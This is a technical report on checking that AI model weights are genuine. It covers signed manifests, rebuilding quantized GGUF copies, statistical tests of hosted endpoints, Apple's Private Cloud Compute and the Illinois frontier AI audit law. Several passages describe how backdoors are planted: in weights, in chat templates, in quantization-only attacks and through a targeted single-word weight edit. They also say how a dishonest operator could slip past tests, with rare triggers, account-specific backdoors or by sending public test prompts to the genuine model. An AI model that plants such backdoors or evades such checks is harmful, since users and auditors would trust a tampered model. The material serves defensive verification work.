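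This version was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU, with the largest gain for SHA-3. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, the default in OMS, because many CPUs have special instructions for it. SHA-256 hashing was up to about 30 times faster on the workstation GPU used for most of the tests and up to 52 times faster on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

GPT2-XL was the largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested, and many current models are more than a hundred times as large. Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs. It is meant to support systems that move files straight from storage to the GPU, but the tests used a compatibility mode that still passed the data through the main processor's memory. Sentry's check is also reliable only if the user's machine runs it honestly.

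Sentry hashes the weights in memory rather than the files on disk, so its digests differ from those in an ordinary OMS manifest. A publisher would have to sign both sets. Sentry's weight verification also doesn't cover the tokenizer or chat template, so a user would need the ordinary manifest to check those.

The other proposal comes from Intel Labs. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar design for Intel GPUs that works with the Atlas prototype. They claim it cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds.

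The size of that gain is uncertain because their estimates for ordinary processors are inconsistent. They put the time for a 100 GB model at several minutes, but they also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each:

```
total data:          10,000 x 50 GB          = 500,000 GB
speed at 50 hours:   500,000 GB / 180,000 s  = 2.8 GB per second
speed at 100 hours:  500,000 GB / 360,000 s  = 1.4 GB per second
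time for 100 GB:     about 36 to 72 seconds
```

Spoczynski and Melara also want the check and the model to run inside the same hardware-protected area, so that nobody can alter the weights after the check but before the model runs. They list this as a future capability that depends on TDX Connect, Intel's planned extension of its trusted execution environment to GPUs.

Their sample code has the gap that the design is meant to close. It reads the model file to compute the hash, then opens the file again to load the model. When a model is too large for the GPU's memory, their method loads, hashes and discards one piece at a time, so the program has to fetch each piece again before using it. A company that adopts either proposal should confirm that its own software keeps the checked bytes in memory until the model runs.

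### Withdrawn models and old releases

A publisher that discovers a backdoor in a model it has already signed can remove the model from its website, but the signature on every existing copy remains valid. Sigstore designed its signatures to remain checkable after the short-lived signing certificate expires. The example verification command in Sigstore's guide takes the model, the signature file, the signer's identity and the login provider, none of which indicates whether the publisher has withdrawn the model.

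Users therefore need another source for this information. A publisher could keep a signed, dated list of withdrawn digests, and a company's software could check it before each load. Without the date, an attacker who can block the newest list could pass off an old one as current. A reviewer should ask how the company would learn of a withdrawal and whether it can find every machine that has the model.

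If a long-lived signing key is stolen, the publisher can tell users to stop accepting it, but this also invalidates the signatures on all its genuine models. Users can't keep accepting just the older signatures, because the thief can backdate new ones. If a login account is stolen instead, Sigstore's log limits the damage because the thief doesn't control when the log records a signature. Users can reject the entries made while the thief had access and accept the rest, if the publisher knows when that period began and ended.

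In a rollback, an attacker gives users an older, genuine release with known flaws, which doesn't require stealing anything. Suppose a publisher signs version 1 in January, finds that its chat template leaks private data, and signs a corrected version 2 in June. An intruder at the registry can replace version 2 with the January files and their signature. Every check succeeds, as in the last row of the four-file example. Maruseac and colleagues listed the model's version among the details they hoped to add to the format later, so a verifier can't rely on finding it in the manifest.

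A company can prevent this by recording the digest of the manifest it approved and refusing to load any other. It can also compare the time of the log entry with the publisher's latest release date. A reviewer with the deployment records can detect a rollback afterwards by comparing the deployed files' digests with those in the publisher's current manifest. Companies sometimes return to an older release on purpose because the new one works badly, so the reviewer should check whether the company approved the change before treating it as an attack.

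## Converted copies: the audit of 198 quantized model repositories

A release manifest covers the files the publisher signed, but people who run a language model on their own computer usually load a quantized copy, often one that somebody else made. In a 2026 preprint, Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of such copies. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and check the result.

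### How quantization works

Publishers often release weights as 16-bit numbers. A quantization program divides the weights into blocks and chooses a scale for each block. It then replaces every weight with a small whole number, called a code. The software that runs the model multiplies the code by the scale to get an approximate weight back. In this invented block of four weights, the scale is 0.06:

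```
original weight      0.31   -0.12    0.06   -0.42
divided by 0.06      5.17   -2.00    1.00   -7.00
code in the file     5      -2       1      -7
code x 0.06          0.30   -0.12    0.06   -0.42
```

Each code fits in 4 bits, so the file, including the scales, shrinks to a little over a quarter of its original size. The conversion introduces a small error, here 0.01 in the first weight.

The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error. A scale of 0.062 would reproduce the first weight exactly but turn the last one into -0.434, so 0.06 is better for this block. Some publishers also use an importance matrix, or imatrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. The program then counts errors in some weights more heavily than in others.

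Quantized files usually come in the GGUF format, and most people make them with the open-source program llama.cpp. Labels such as Q4_K_M and Q8_0 indicate the main precision, roughly 4 and 8 bits per weight.

### Why the original signature doesn't cover the copy

If a volunteer quantizes a company's signed model and uploads the result, the new file will not match any digest in the company's manifest. The volunteer can sign that file, but the signature shows only who published the copy, not whether it is a faithful conversion of the company's weights.

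A company can avoid the problem by making the copies itself. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated workflow that converts the company's Granite models and publishes the quantized versions under IBM's name. IBM can sign those files as it would any other release.

To check a volunteer's copy, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the company's weights and compare the digests, which Liu and Tsai call re-derivation. This gives a clear answer only if an honest conversion always produces the same bytes.

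### Reproducible builds in Debian

Ordinary software has the same problem, because most people install compiled programs and can't tell whether they match the published source code. The remedy is reproducible builds. Levsen (2026) gives the usual definition in *reproduce.debian.net*: a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical files.

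Much of this work began in Debian, a free operating system. Members of its community launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015, according to *Lila* (2026). When Debian's machines build a package, they write a .buildinfo file that records the build environment. A separate service uses this file to repeat the build and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. In May 2026 Levsen reported a success rate of 97.2 percent for forky, Debian's next release, on amd64, the processor type in most PCs. The most common causes of failure were timestamps and build folder names.

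Reproducible Builds also runs a stress test that deliberately changes the build conditions, and lists 95.4 percent of forky's amd64 packages as passing. Liu and Tsai compare quantized models with an earlier result from that test. The .buildinfo service is a closer comparison, since it also tries to recreate a specific published file from a record of how it was made. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team, in *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), argues that recreating the published file is the test that matters to users.

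Debian has started to enforce reproducibility. On 10 May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that new packages could no longer enter the testing version if the service couldn't reproduce them. The same applies to packages that are no longer reproducible, though maintainers can ask for exceptions. Few other projects come close to this standard. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites research that found generally low reproducibility rates in several package collections, including PyPI.

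### What the 198 repositories recorded

Liu and Tsai started with the 200 GGUF repositories that had the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably the Q4_K_M version, and downloaded only its header, the first 8 to 16 megabytes. They also read each repository's file list and model card, which, like the header, are available to a read-only reviewer.

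To pass, a repository had to disclose everything an outsider would need to repeat the quantization:

| Information | Repositories that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any imatrix | 148 of 198 |
| Release of llama.cpp | 19 of 198 |
| Compiler, processor type and floating-point setting | 0 of 198 |
| Everything needed | 0 of 198 |

The figure of 148 is an upper limit because it includes repositories that only name a base model with public weights, and for a fine-tuned model those are the parent's weights. The number drops to 111 if the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file. Liu and Tsai also assumed that a publisher had not used an imatrix when they found no trace of one, although llama.cpp has an option to hide it.

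The result is zero partly because the GGUF file format has no standard field for the build environment. Publishers could still have described it in the model card, so Liu and Tsai searched all 198 cards. Sixty mentioned platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model. One card listed some build settings, but not enough to pass.

The result therefore measures record-keeping, not whether the files can be reproduced. A verifier can guess the missing settings, repeat the conversion and compare digests. Matching digests confirm the conversion even if the settings were guessed. Liu and Tsai did this successfully for at least three of the 198 files they had chosen. Nobody has tried it across the whole sample, so the share of reproducible files is unknown.

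### Rebuilding eight files

For a closer test, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files in four repositories from bartowski, an account that discloses more than most publishers. Each repository included the full-precision weights and the imatrix, and its card named the llama.cpp release.

Using only the information on the card, they reproduced one of the eight files. The card omitted the recipe, meaning the precision of each tensor, and a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. The label Q4_K_M stands for a standard recipe, but the publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision. A verifier can copy the precision of each tensor from the finished file's header.

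With both details, they rebuilt seven of the eight files bit for bit on an x86 machine, the type in most PCs, and five on an arm64 machine, an Apple computer. The table gives the number of tensors that matched:

| File | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, both details | arm64, both details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
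| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 at most | 141 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

The two Q8_0 files that failed only on arm64 each had one tensor with all-zero blocks. The two processor types wrote different bytes for those blocks, but the bytes represent the same numbers. The 7B model's Q4_K_M file failed everywhere. The publisher had made it with an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none reproduced the file. An untampered file can therefore fail a rebuild, so a mismatch proves tampering only when the verifier knows the original environment.

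The recipe mattered beyond these eight files. For the 0.8B model, Liu and Tsai rebuilt none of the 23 published versions from the label alone, but all 23 with the recipe. They had a similar result with one of IBM's Granite models, but the same account had quantized that model too. The seven-out-of-eight result therefore applies to one careful publisher and can't be generalized to all of Hugging Face.

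The study is also a single preprint by two researchers. Liu and Tsai have published their list of repositories, their scripts and their raw data, so others can easily check the count of zero.

### Why compilers produce different bytes

Many calculations multiply two numbers and add a third. Some processors can do this as one fused step and round once at the end, while separate steps round twice. On an imaginary machine that keeps three significant digits, the results differ:

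```
1.23 x 4.56 - 5.60

separate steps:   1.23 x 4.56 = 5.6088, rounded to 5.61
                  5.61 - 5.60   = 0.01
fused step:       5.6088 - 5.60 = 0.0088
```

In floating-point contraction, the compiler fuses the steps. By default, the compiler on the arm64 machine fused them and the one on the x86 machine didn't. The difference usually has no effect, but when two scales are almost equally good for a block, it can change which one the program selects, which can then change the codes in the block.

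The problem also occurs outside llama.cpp. 3GPP's *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"* records that Apple's compiler began to fuse these steps by default in version 14. The change altered the output of a program that was supposed to give bit-exact results, so the developers turned the fusing off.

Liu and Tsai tested the same setting, `-ffp-contract=off`, on a model with 1.5 billion weights in four formats. With the default settings, the two machines produced identical files in only one format, Q8_0. With contraction off, the files matched in all four formats.

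With the setting, perplexity (lower is better) rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 percent. The change was too small to distinguish from chance, but Liu and Tsai measured it for only one model, one format and one collection of text. In July 2026, a developer proposed making the setting the default in llama.cpp, and the proposal was still open in September.

### Why a near match is not enough

Debian's developers can remove a timestamp without changing what a program does. In a quantized model, the differences are in the weights, so a verifier can't remove them before comparing two files. The verifier might instead accept a copy whose weights are nearly the same as the rebuilt file's.

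Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering such a tolerance would let through. They counted the weights that differed by more than a tenth of their tensor's standard deviation. Untampered conversions on different machines differed by that much in up to 0.19 percent of weights. A verifier who allows for this would miss about two million small random changes in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

Carefully placed changes are even harder to notice. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the numbers for a single word and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks flagged the change, which only an exact comparison would have caught. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

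### What the manifest for a copy should record

To make an exact comparison possible, whoever quantizes the model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy. An invented example:

```
source weights   SHA-256 of the full-precision GGUF file
recipe           Q4_K_M, plus the precision of every tensor
calibration      SHA-256 of the imatrix file
environment      llama.cpp release; compiler and version;
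                 processor type; contraction off
other parts      SHA-256 of the tokenizer, chat template and metadata
result           SHA-256 of the quantized file
```

The publisher has to supply the imatrix, because naming the sample text is not enough to reproduce it exactly. Liu and Tsai recomputed the imatrix for the 0.8B model from the text that its card linked to. None of the 186 entries matched the published values exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.006 percent. When they quantized the model with their own imatrix, 141 of the 335 tensors changed.

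The source weights need a further check. The original publisher usually signs safetensors files, which the volunteer converts to a full-precision GGUF file before quantizing. An attacker could alter the weights during this first conversion. Liu and Tsai repeated it for one repository and got exactly the same file. Debian's developers face a similar gap between the original code and Debian's source packages, and Phoronix's *debaudit Announced As Debian Source Package Auditor* describes a set of tools for checking it.

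The tokenizer and chat template also need their own comparison with the original publisher's versions. In the eight-file trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, partly because llama.cpp writes the imatrix's local file path into the metadata. They took the template from the published copy, so a malicious template would have passed into the rebuilt file unnoticed.

None of the standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the imatrix or a usable description of the build environment. The IETF draft by Sharif, which has a newer version dated 26 August 2026, includes a digest that identifies the quantization program but not how to build an equivalent one on another machine. SLSA provenance has general fields that could hold the missing details. A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs and publishes attestations of successful rebuilds.

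Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders sign their results and enter them in a transparency log, where a read-only reviewer could look them up. If an honest conversion has only one possible output, a single honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered copy. Debian has not fully solved this part either. Levsen asked his audience to run more rebuilding services so that nobody had to rely on his, and listed comparison through transparency logs as future work.

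### Spot checks

Rebuilding only a random sample of a file looks like a cheaper option. Suppose the file has a million units, each a small group of weights, and an attacker has altered 1,000 of them. A randomly chosen unit is unaltered with a probability of 0.999, so for 3,000 checks:

```
chance of missing every altered unit:   0.999^3000  = about 0.05
chance of catching at least one:        1 - 0.05    = about 0.95
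```

Three thousand checks out of a million is a good bargain, but it depends on the attacker having changed many units. The fewer the changes, the more checks a verifier needs for the same 95 percent chance:

| Altered units in a million | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Spot checks are weakest against attacks that alter few units, such as the targeted change to a single word's numbers. Their savings are also smaller than they appear in the table. If the original publisher signed one digest for the whole weights file, the verifier has to download the entire file, about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights, to confirm that the source of each unit is genuine. Liu and Tsai conclude that rebuilding everything is better wherever exact rebuilding is possible.

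### What a faithful copy can still contain

Re-deriving a copy shows that it is the correct result of the stated inputs. If the source weights contain a backdoor, a correct conversion can carry it into the copy, and every digest will match. Levsen makes the same point about Debian, where insecure software remains insecure after a reproducible build.

Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after someone quantizes them. The volunteer who makes the copy does nothing wrong, and safety tests on the original model can miss the problem. Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one such attack on a small model and did not get it to work, but they call this a preliminary attempt. A reviewer should therefore look for an evaluation of the quantized file itself, identified by its digest. The choice of imatrix also affects the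 result, but a manifest shows only which one the publisher used, not whether it was a safe choice.

A correct conversion can also produce a copy that doesn't work properly. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines this separate problem, testing whether quantized files work and investigating why some don't. Liu and Tsai note that the study covered 327 files and found defects even in official releases.

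## Hosted models: testing whether an endpoint serves the released weights

Many people use a model without having a copy of it. They send prompts to an endpoint, the web address of an operator's servers, which run the model and return text. These users can't check the model against a release manifest because they have no file to hash. An operator could link to a correctly signed manifest and run a different model.

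### What an operator can change

| Change | Ordinary reason | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Each GPU can serve more users | Activating a backdoor that appears only after quantization |
| System prompt (standing instructions added to every request) | Tone and house rules | Hidden instructions |
| Sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks words | Steadier or more varied answers | Little by themselves |
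| Fine-tuning | Better results on customers' tasks | Planting a backdoor |
| A different model | Lower cost | Serving a model with a known flaw |

Most of these changes save money or improve the service. An operator who secretly uses a cheaper model for some requests is cheating customers, but probably isn't trying to make the answers harmful. Tampering is a change meant to make the model misbehave. A tester can rarely tell from the responses whether a change was tampering or a way to save money. Cost-saving changes can also affect security, because any safety tests were run on a different model from the one in use.

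### Gao and colleagues' test of 31 Llama endpoints

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether an endpoint serves the released weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the weights, repeating each prompt several times because a model's answers vary. The test then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

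It compares answers position by position. In this invented example, each source answers one prompt twice:

```
trusted copy    the river runs north      the river runs south
endpoint        a stream flows north      a stream flows east

matching words, trusted copy with itself     3
matching words, endpoint with itself         3
matching words, one against the other        0.25 on average
distance = 3 + 3 - (2 x 0.25)                = 5.5
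```

If the endpoint ran the same model, answers would match across the two groups about as often as within them, and the distance would be close to zero. The tester can estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce by shuffling the answers between the groups many times and recalculating the distance each time.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected about ten answers per prompt from each source, each up to 50 tokens long. In simulations, the test's median power (the chance that it flags a real change) was 77.4 percent against quantization and watermarking, which hides statistical patterns in text to mark it as machine-made. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

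In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, accepting either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon Bedrock. Some differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A flagged endpoint gives different answers from the reference, but it may still run the same weights. An operator using Meta's exact files could fail by ignoring a requested sampling setting. Passing is also weak evidence that an endpoint serves the released weights. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed, so either the tested ones ran at full precision or the test missed the difference. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no operator saw the results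 before publication.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later tested the method on models quantized to 8 bits in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. For the smaller models, its statistical power stayed below 20 percent and was usually near 5 percent. Gao and colleagues had reported good results at 8 bits, and it is unclear why the results differ. Cai and colleagues also measured large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable operator, and attributed these to differences in the software that runs the models. Such differences may also explain why some of the 11 endpoints were flagged.

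### Swapping the model for some requests

An operator can make a swap harder to notice by sending only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester needs the advertised model's weights but sees only text from the endpoint.

The test runs each answer through the advertised model and measures its surprisal, which is higher the less likely the model is to produce that answer. It then compares this value with the surprisal of the model's typical answers to the same prompt. If a typical answer has a surprisal of 60, with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a surprisal of 78 scores (78 - 60) / 5 = 3.6. The test counts every score above 3.

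An honest operator might use a higher temperature, the main setting for randomness, which makes all answers more surprising. The test first finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero. This removes a shift that affects the whole batch, while individual answers from another model still stand out. Finally, the tester compares the count with the highest that honest settings would normally produce, based on 16 to 19 configurations run on a local copy.

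These are the detection rates when a substitute answered 10 percent of 200 requests for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside operator | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

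The last two rows give results for nominally the same older model on two platforms, and the rate for long answers is 69 percent on the first and zero on the second. How an operator runs a model can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of model.

Mei and colleagues also tried the test on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, and the worst false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. They chose these endpoints based on the operators' own descriptions and a short check of the temperature setting. Nobody verified the weights, so if an operator was secretly using another model, a low alarm rate there meant the test had missed it. They also simulated the substitutions by mixing real answers from the substitute models with answers from a local copy.

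### Moonshot AI's checks on companies serving Kimi

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies sell access to them. Moonshot found that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across these vendors. It released a public test so that customers could compare vendors on more than price and speed, as its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool calls, which are a model's requests for another program to do something, such as search the web. It records how often the model makes these calls and whether they are correctly formatted. In its results of 15 November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint made 1,958 tool calls and its faster Turbo version made 1,984. The vendor Fireworks made 1,703, all correctly formatted, so a test of formatting alone would have missed the difference.

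Moonshot released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant part of the earlier odd results to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then enforced the correct settings on its own endpoint but still found widespread differences between vendors. One check uses long answers to mathematics problems, because short tests can miss quantization damage and faults in how a server stores its intermediate results. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

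These checks help customers see whether a vendor runs Kimi well, but they don't show which weights it is serving. A fine-tuned copy with a backdoor could score just as highly. Several of the tests are public, so a dishonest vendor could recognize the questions and send them to the genuine model. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the vendors it grades.

### Rare triggers and false alarms

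A backdoor stays hidden unless a prompt contains its trigger. The trigger in the timdedid chat templates was the common phrase "What is", but an operator could use a much rarer one. An operator could also apply the backdoor only to one customer's account, so a tester with a different account would see normal answers.

Changes that appear at random are also hard to catch if they are rare. If an operator alters one answer in 10,000, a test of 200 requests has about a 2 percent chance of including an altered answer. One would not be enough anyway, since for short Qwen answers API-TAIL raises an alarm only after finding more than seven atypical answers in 200. Even when the older Qwen model from the outside operator answered 5 percent of requests, the test caught it 9 percent of the time.

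Careless fine-tuning is easier to find. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it using Wikipedia passages as prompts. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can make a narrower change, as Liu and Tsai did when they altered the numbers for a single word.

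False alarms come from the same rounding differences that make training runs and quantized files hard to reproduce. If two possible next words are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Comparing answers word for word would therefore wrongly flag many honest operators. Statistical tests are less sensitive to rounding, but an operator's software or settings can still make the released model look like a different one.

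Testers can reduce false alarms by accepting more configurations as honest, but this also makes real changes harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues calibrated two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to accept all their honest configurations, neither detected a 10 percent substitution in 200 requests. API-TAIL's list of accepted configurations includes five common settings that discourage repetition. When the researchers removed these settings, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9 percent of audits of short answers. Because the test tolerates a range of configurations, endpoints that openly used 4-bit weights almost always passed on short answers.

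At the 6.9 percent false-alarm rate measured for the worst endpoint, an honest operator tested every week would face three or four false alarms a year. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the test with new prompts and ask the operator for its settings.

A read-only reviewer can't send prompts, but can examine somebody else's test report. The report should give the dates, prompts, number of answers, requested settings, digest of the reference weights, and the settings the tester accepted as honest.

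### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A mathematical proof that a server ran a particular model on a particular input would make statistical tests unnecessary. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Trusted hardware, which signs a measurement of the software it loads, is much faster. The largest public example is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac.

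Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a device decides whether to trust a server:

1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in a public transparency log.
2. The device receives signed measurements and a public key from several servers.
3. It checks that the hardware certificates are valid and that the measurements match a release in the log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.

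A server running unlisted software therefore can't read the request. The servers also have no remote login for administrators, and the hardware prevents anyone from adding code after startup.

Apple publishes the software itself so that researchers can look for flaws. It promised to do this within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related software update comes out first. A device may therefore trust a release before outsiders can inspect it, but the log commits Apple to that exact release, so researchers can check it later.

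Users still have to trust Apple in other ways. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a rival design, points out that Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware. It also notes that outsiders can inspect the published software but can't rebuild all of it from source. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, based on a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, adds that the evidence would be worthless if Apple had created the servers' secret keys carelessly. Mortensen, who sells a competing service, doesn't allege that this happened.

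### Whether the measurements cover the weights

Apple designed PCC mainly to protect privacy, so the log serves a different purpose from a release manifest. Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code", and weights are data. In the same document, Apple says that code and "model assets" have the same protection against alteration on the server, but it doesn't specify that the public log includes a digest of the weights.

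Measured software can protect weights indirectly. If the software contains the digest of one weights file and refuses any other, its measurement identifies the weights too. If the software accepts any file with Apple's signature, the measurement shows only that Apple approved the weights, and Apple could switch models without a new log entry. A reviewer has to find out which case applies.

The distinction matters because models and settings can arrive separately from the main software. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, recorded a table of contents for Apple's PCC security guide. It mentions "cloud-distributed assets" and settings that can be changed while a server is running. It is unclear from the entry whether those assets include weights. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) had warned about this kind of gap, citing the company's own attack that swaps a model's weights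 as a program loads them. That attack relies on pickle files, and the warning is not evidence that it would work on PCC.

Apple's models also have no public weights to compare with. For an openly released model, the operator could include the digest of the publisher's manifest in the attestation, and users' software could reject any other value. The IETF's February 2026 draft has fields for this purpose.

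### PCC on Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres. The newer system addresses part of the criticism about Apple vouching for itself:

| | PCC in Apple's data centres | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Apple's own | Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip |
| Who vouches for the hardware | Apple | At least two independent vendors, for parts that could leak user data |
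| Record of machines | A certificate for each server | An append-only ledger of all the hardware |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Status when announced | In use | Preview, with some protections still to come |

With two vendors, an attacker who obtains one vendor's signing keys can't forge the complete evidence for those parts. But Apple still decides which software its devices accept, and the announcement does not mention measuring the weights. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the rollout would continue through the summer, with an updated security guide to follow later in the year. A reviewer should confirm which protections are active before relying on the full list.

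PCC serves only Apple's own products. For other companies, Google Cloud offers software that lets an application check a server's attestation before sending a prompt. The OpenPcc prototype does something similar with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and its source code is public so that outsiders can rebuild the software and compare measurements. In a test with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it added less than 10 percent to the GPU's computing time per request. Its threat model covers operators who want to read users' data but not poisoned training data, so a reviewer would still have to check whether the attested values include the weights.

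### Deployment records inside the operator

A reviewer with access to the operator's internal records can check things that no outside test can reach:

| Record to request | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Digest of each file at every load, by server | Connects the running model to the release manifest |
| Deployment history, with dates and approvers | Shows which model ran when an incident happened |
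| Routing rules, including trials and fallbacks | Reveals other models behind the same name |
| System prompt, chat template, sampling settings, precision and any adapters | Explains differences that an outside test found |
| Hardware attestations | Provides evidence that staff can't easily write themselves |
| GPU inventory or cloud bills | Tests whether the claimed model could have run there |

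The routing rules are especially valuable because they can expose a swap too small for statistics to find. In this invented example, customers see only one model name:

```
public name     garden-27b

95% of requests    weights f93, 16-bit, system prompt 2b7
 5% of requests    weights 77d, 4-bit,  system prompt 2b7
rule               account 4471 always receives weights 77d
```

An outside tester who sent 200 requests would get about ten answers from the second set of weights and might well notice nothing. The reviewer can see the split immediately and should ask where weights 77d came from and why one account always receives them. The operator may have a good reason, such as a trial the customer agreed to.

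The hardware inventory allows a rough check on the claimed precision. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB for the weights alone at 16 bits per weight, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. If the operator claims to serve it at 16 bits but gives each copy a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, the claim is almost certainly wrong. Bills from an outside cloud provider are better evidence than the operator's own inventory.

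The operator writes most of the other records, and a digest in a load log is only as reliable as the program that computed it, so the reviewer should read that program too. An outside examination of the operator's procedures can also help. For example, Apple published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined management's claims about its controls over the system that prepares PCC servers. The examination covered the year to 31 July 2025. Such a report covers whether the controls worked, but a reviewer would still need the load logs to learn which weights ran on a particular day.

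The reviewer can then test the records by tracing individual requests. Customers' complaints and an outside tester's report supply times and request numbers that the operator did not choose. For each request, the operator should be able to identify the server, the routing rule and the digest of the weights that produced the answer. If the operator deletes routing logs after 30 days, nobody can trace an answer from last year in this way.

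## What an auditor can certify: frontier AI audit laws and a worked review

A reviewer can usually see an operator's load logs and routing rules only if the operator agrees. Illinois has passed the first U.S. law that requires third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in early July 2026, and the audit requirement begins in 2028.

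### What Illinois requires

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits only of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets that definition, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier model law has this requirement.

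The company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor checks compliance with this duty and with the other rules in the same section of the Act, such as the one requiring a public report on each new model. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the required audit doesn't cover it. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

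The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking the company's own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

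Legislators can still amend the Act before the first audits. The state can also accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, if that law or document requires equivalent audits and incident reports.

### Whether the audit covers weights and pipelines

The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The audit therefore covers weight security, but the Act does not mention build workflows, training-data inventories, release manifests or chat templates. An auditor would examine these only if the company includes them in its framework, or if they affect who can change the weights.

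The Act doesn't define "unreleased", which makes the word ambiguous for a hosted model, since customers can use the model although its weights have never left the company. The audit covers the weights for as long as the company keeps them private if the word refers to the weights, but coverage ends on launch day if it refers to the model. The first reading fits the phrase better, but an auditor should have the company confirm it in writing. Either way, the provision doesn't cover weights that anyone can download or quantized copies made by volunteers.

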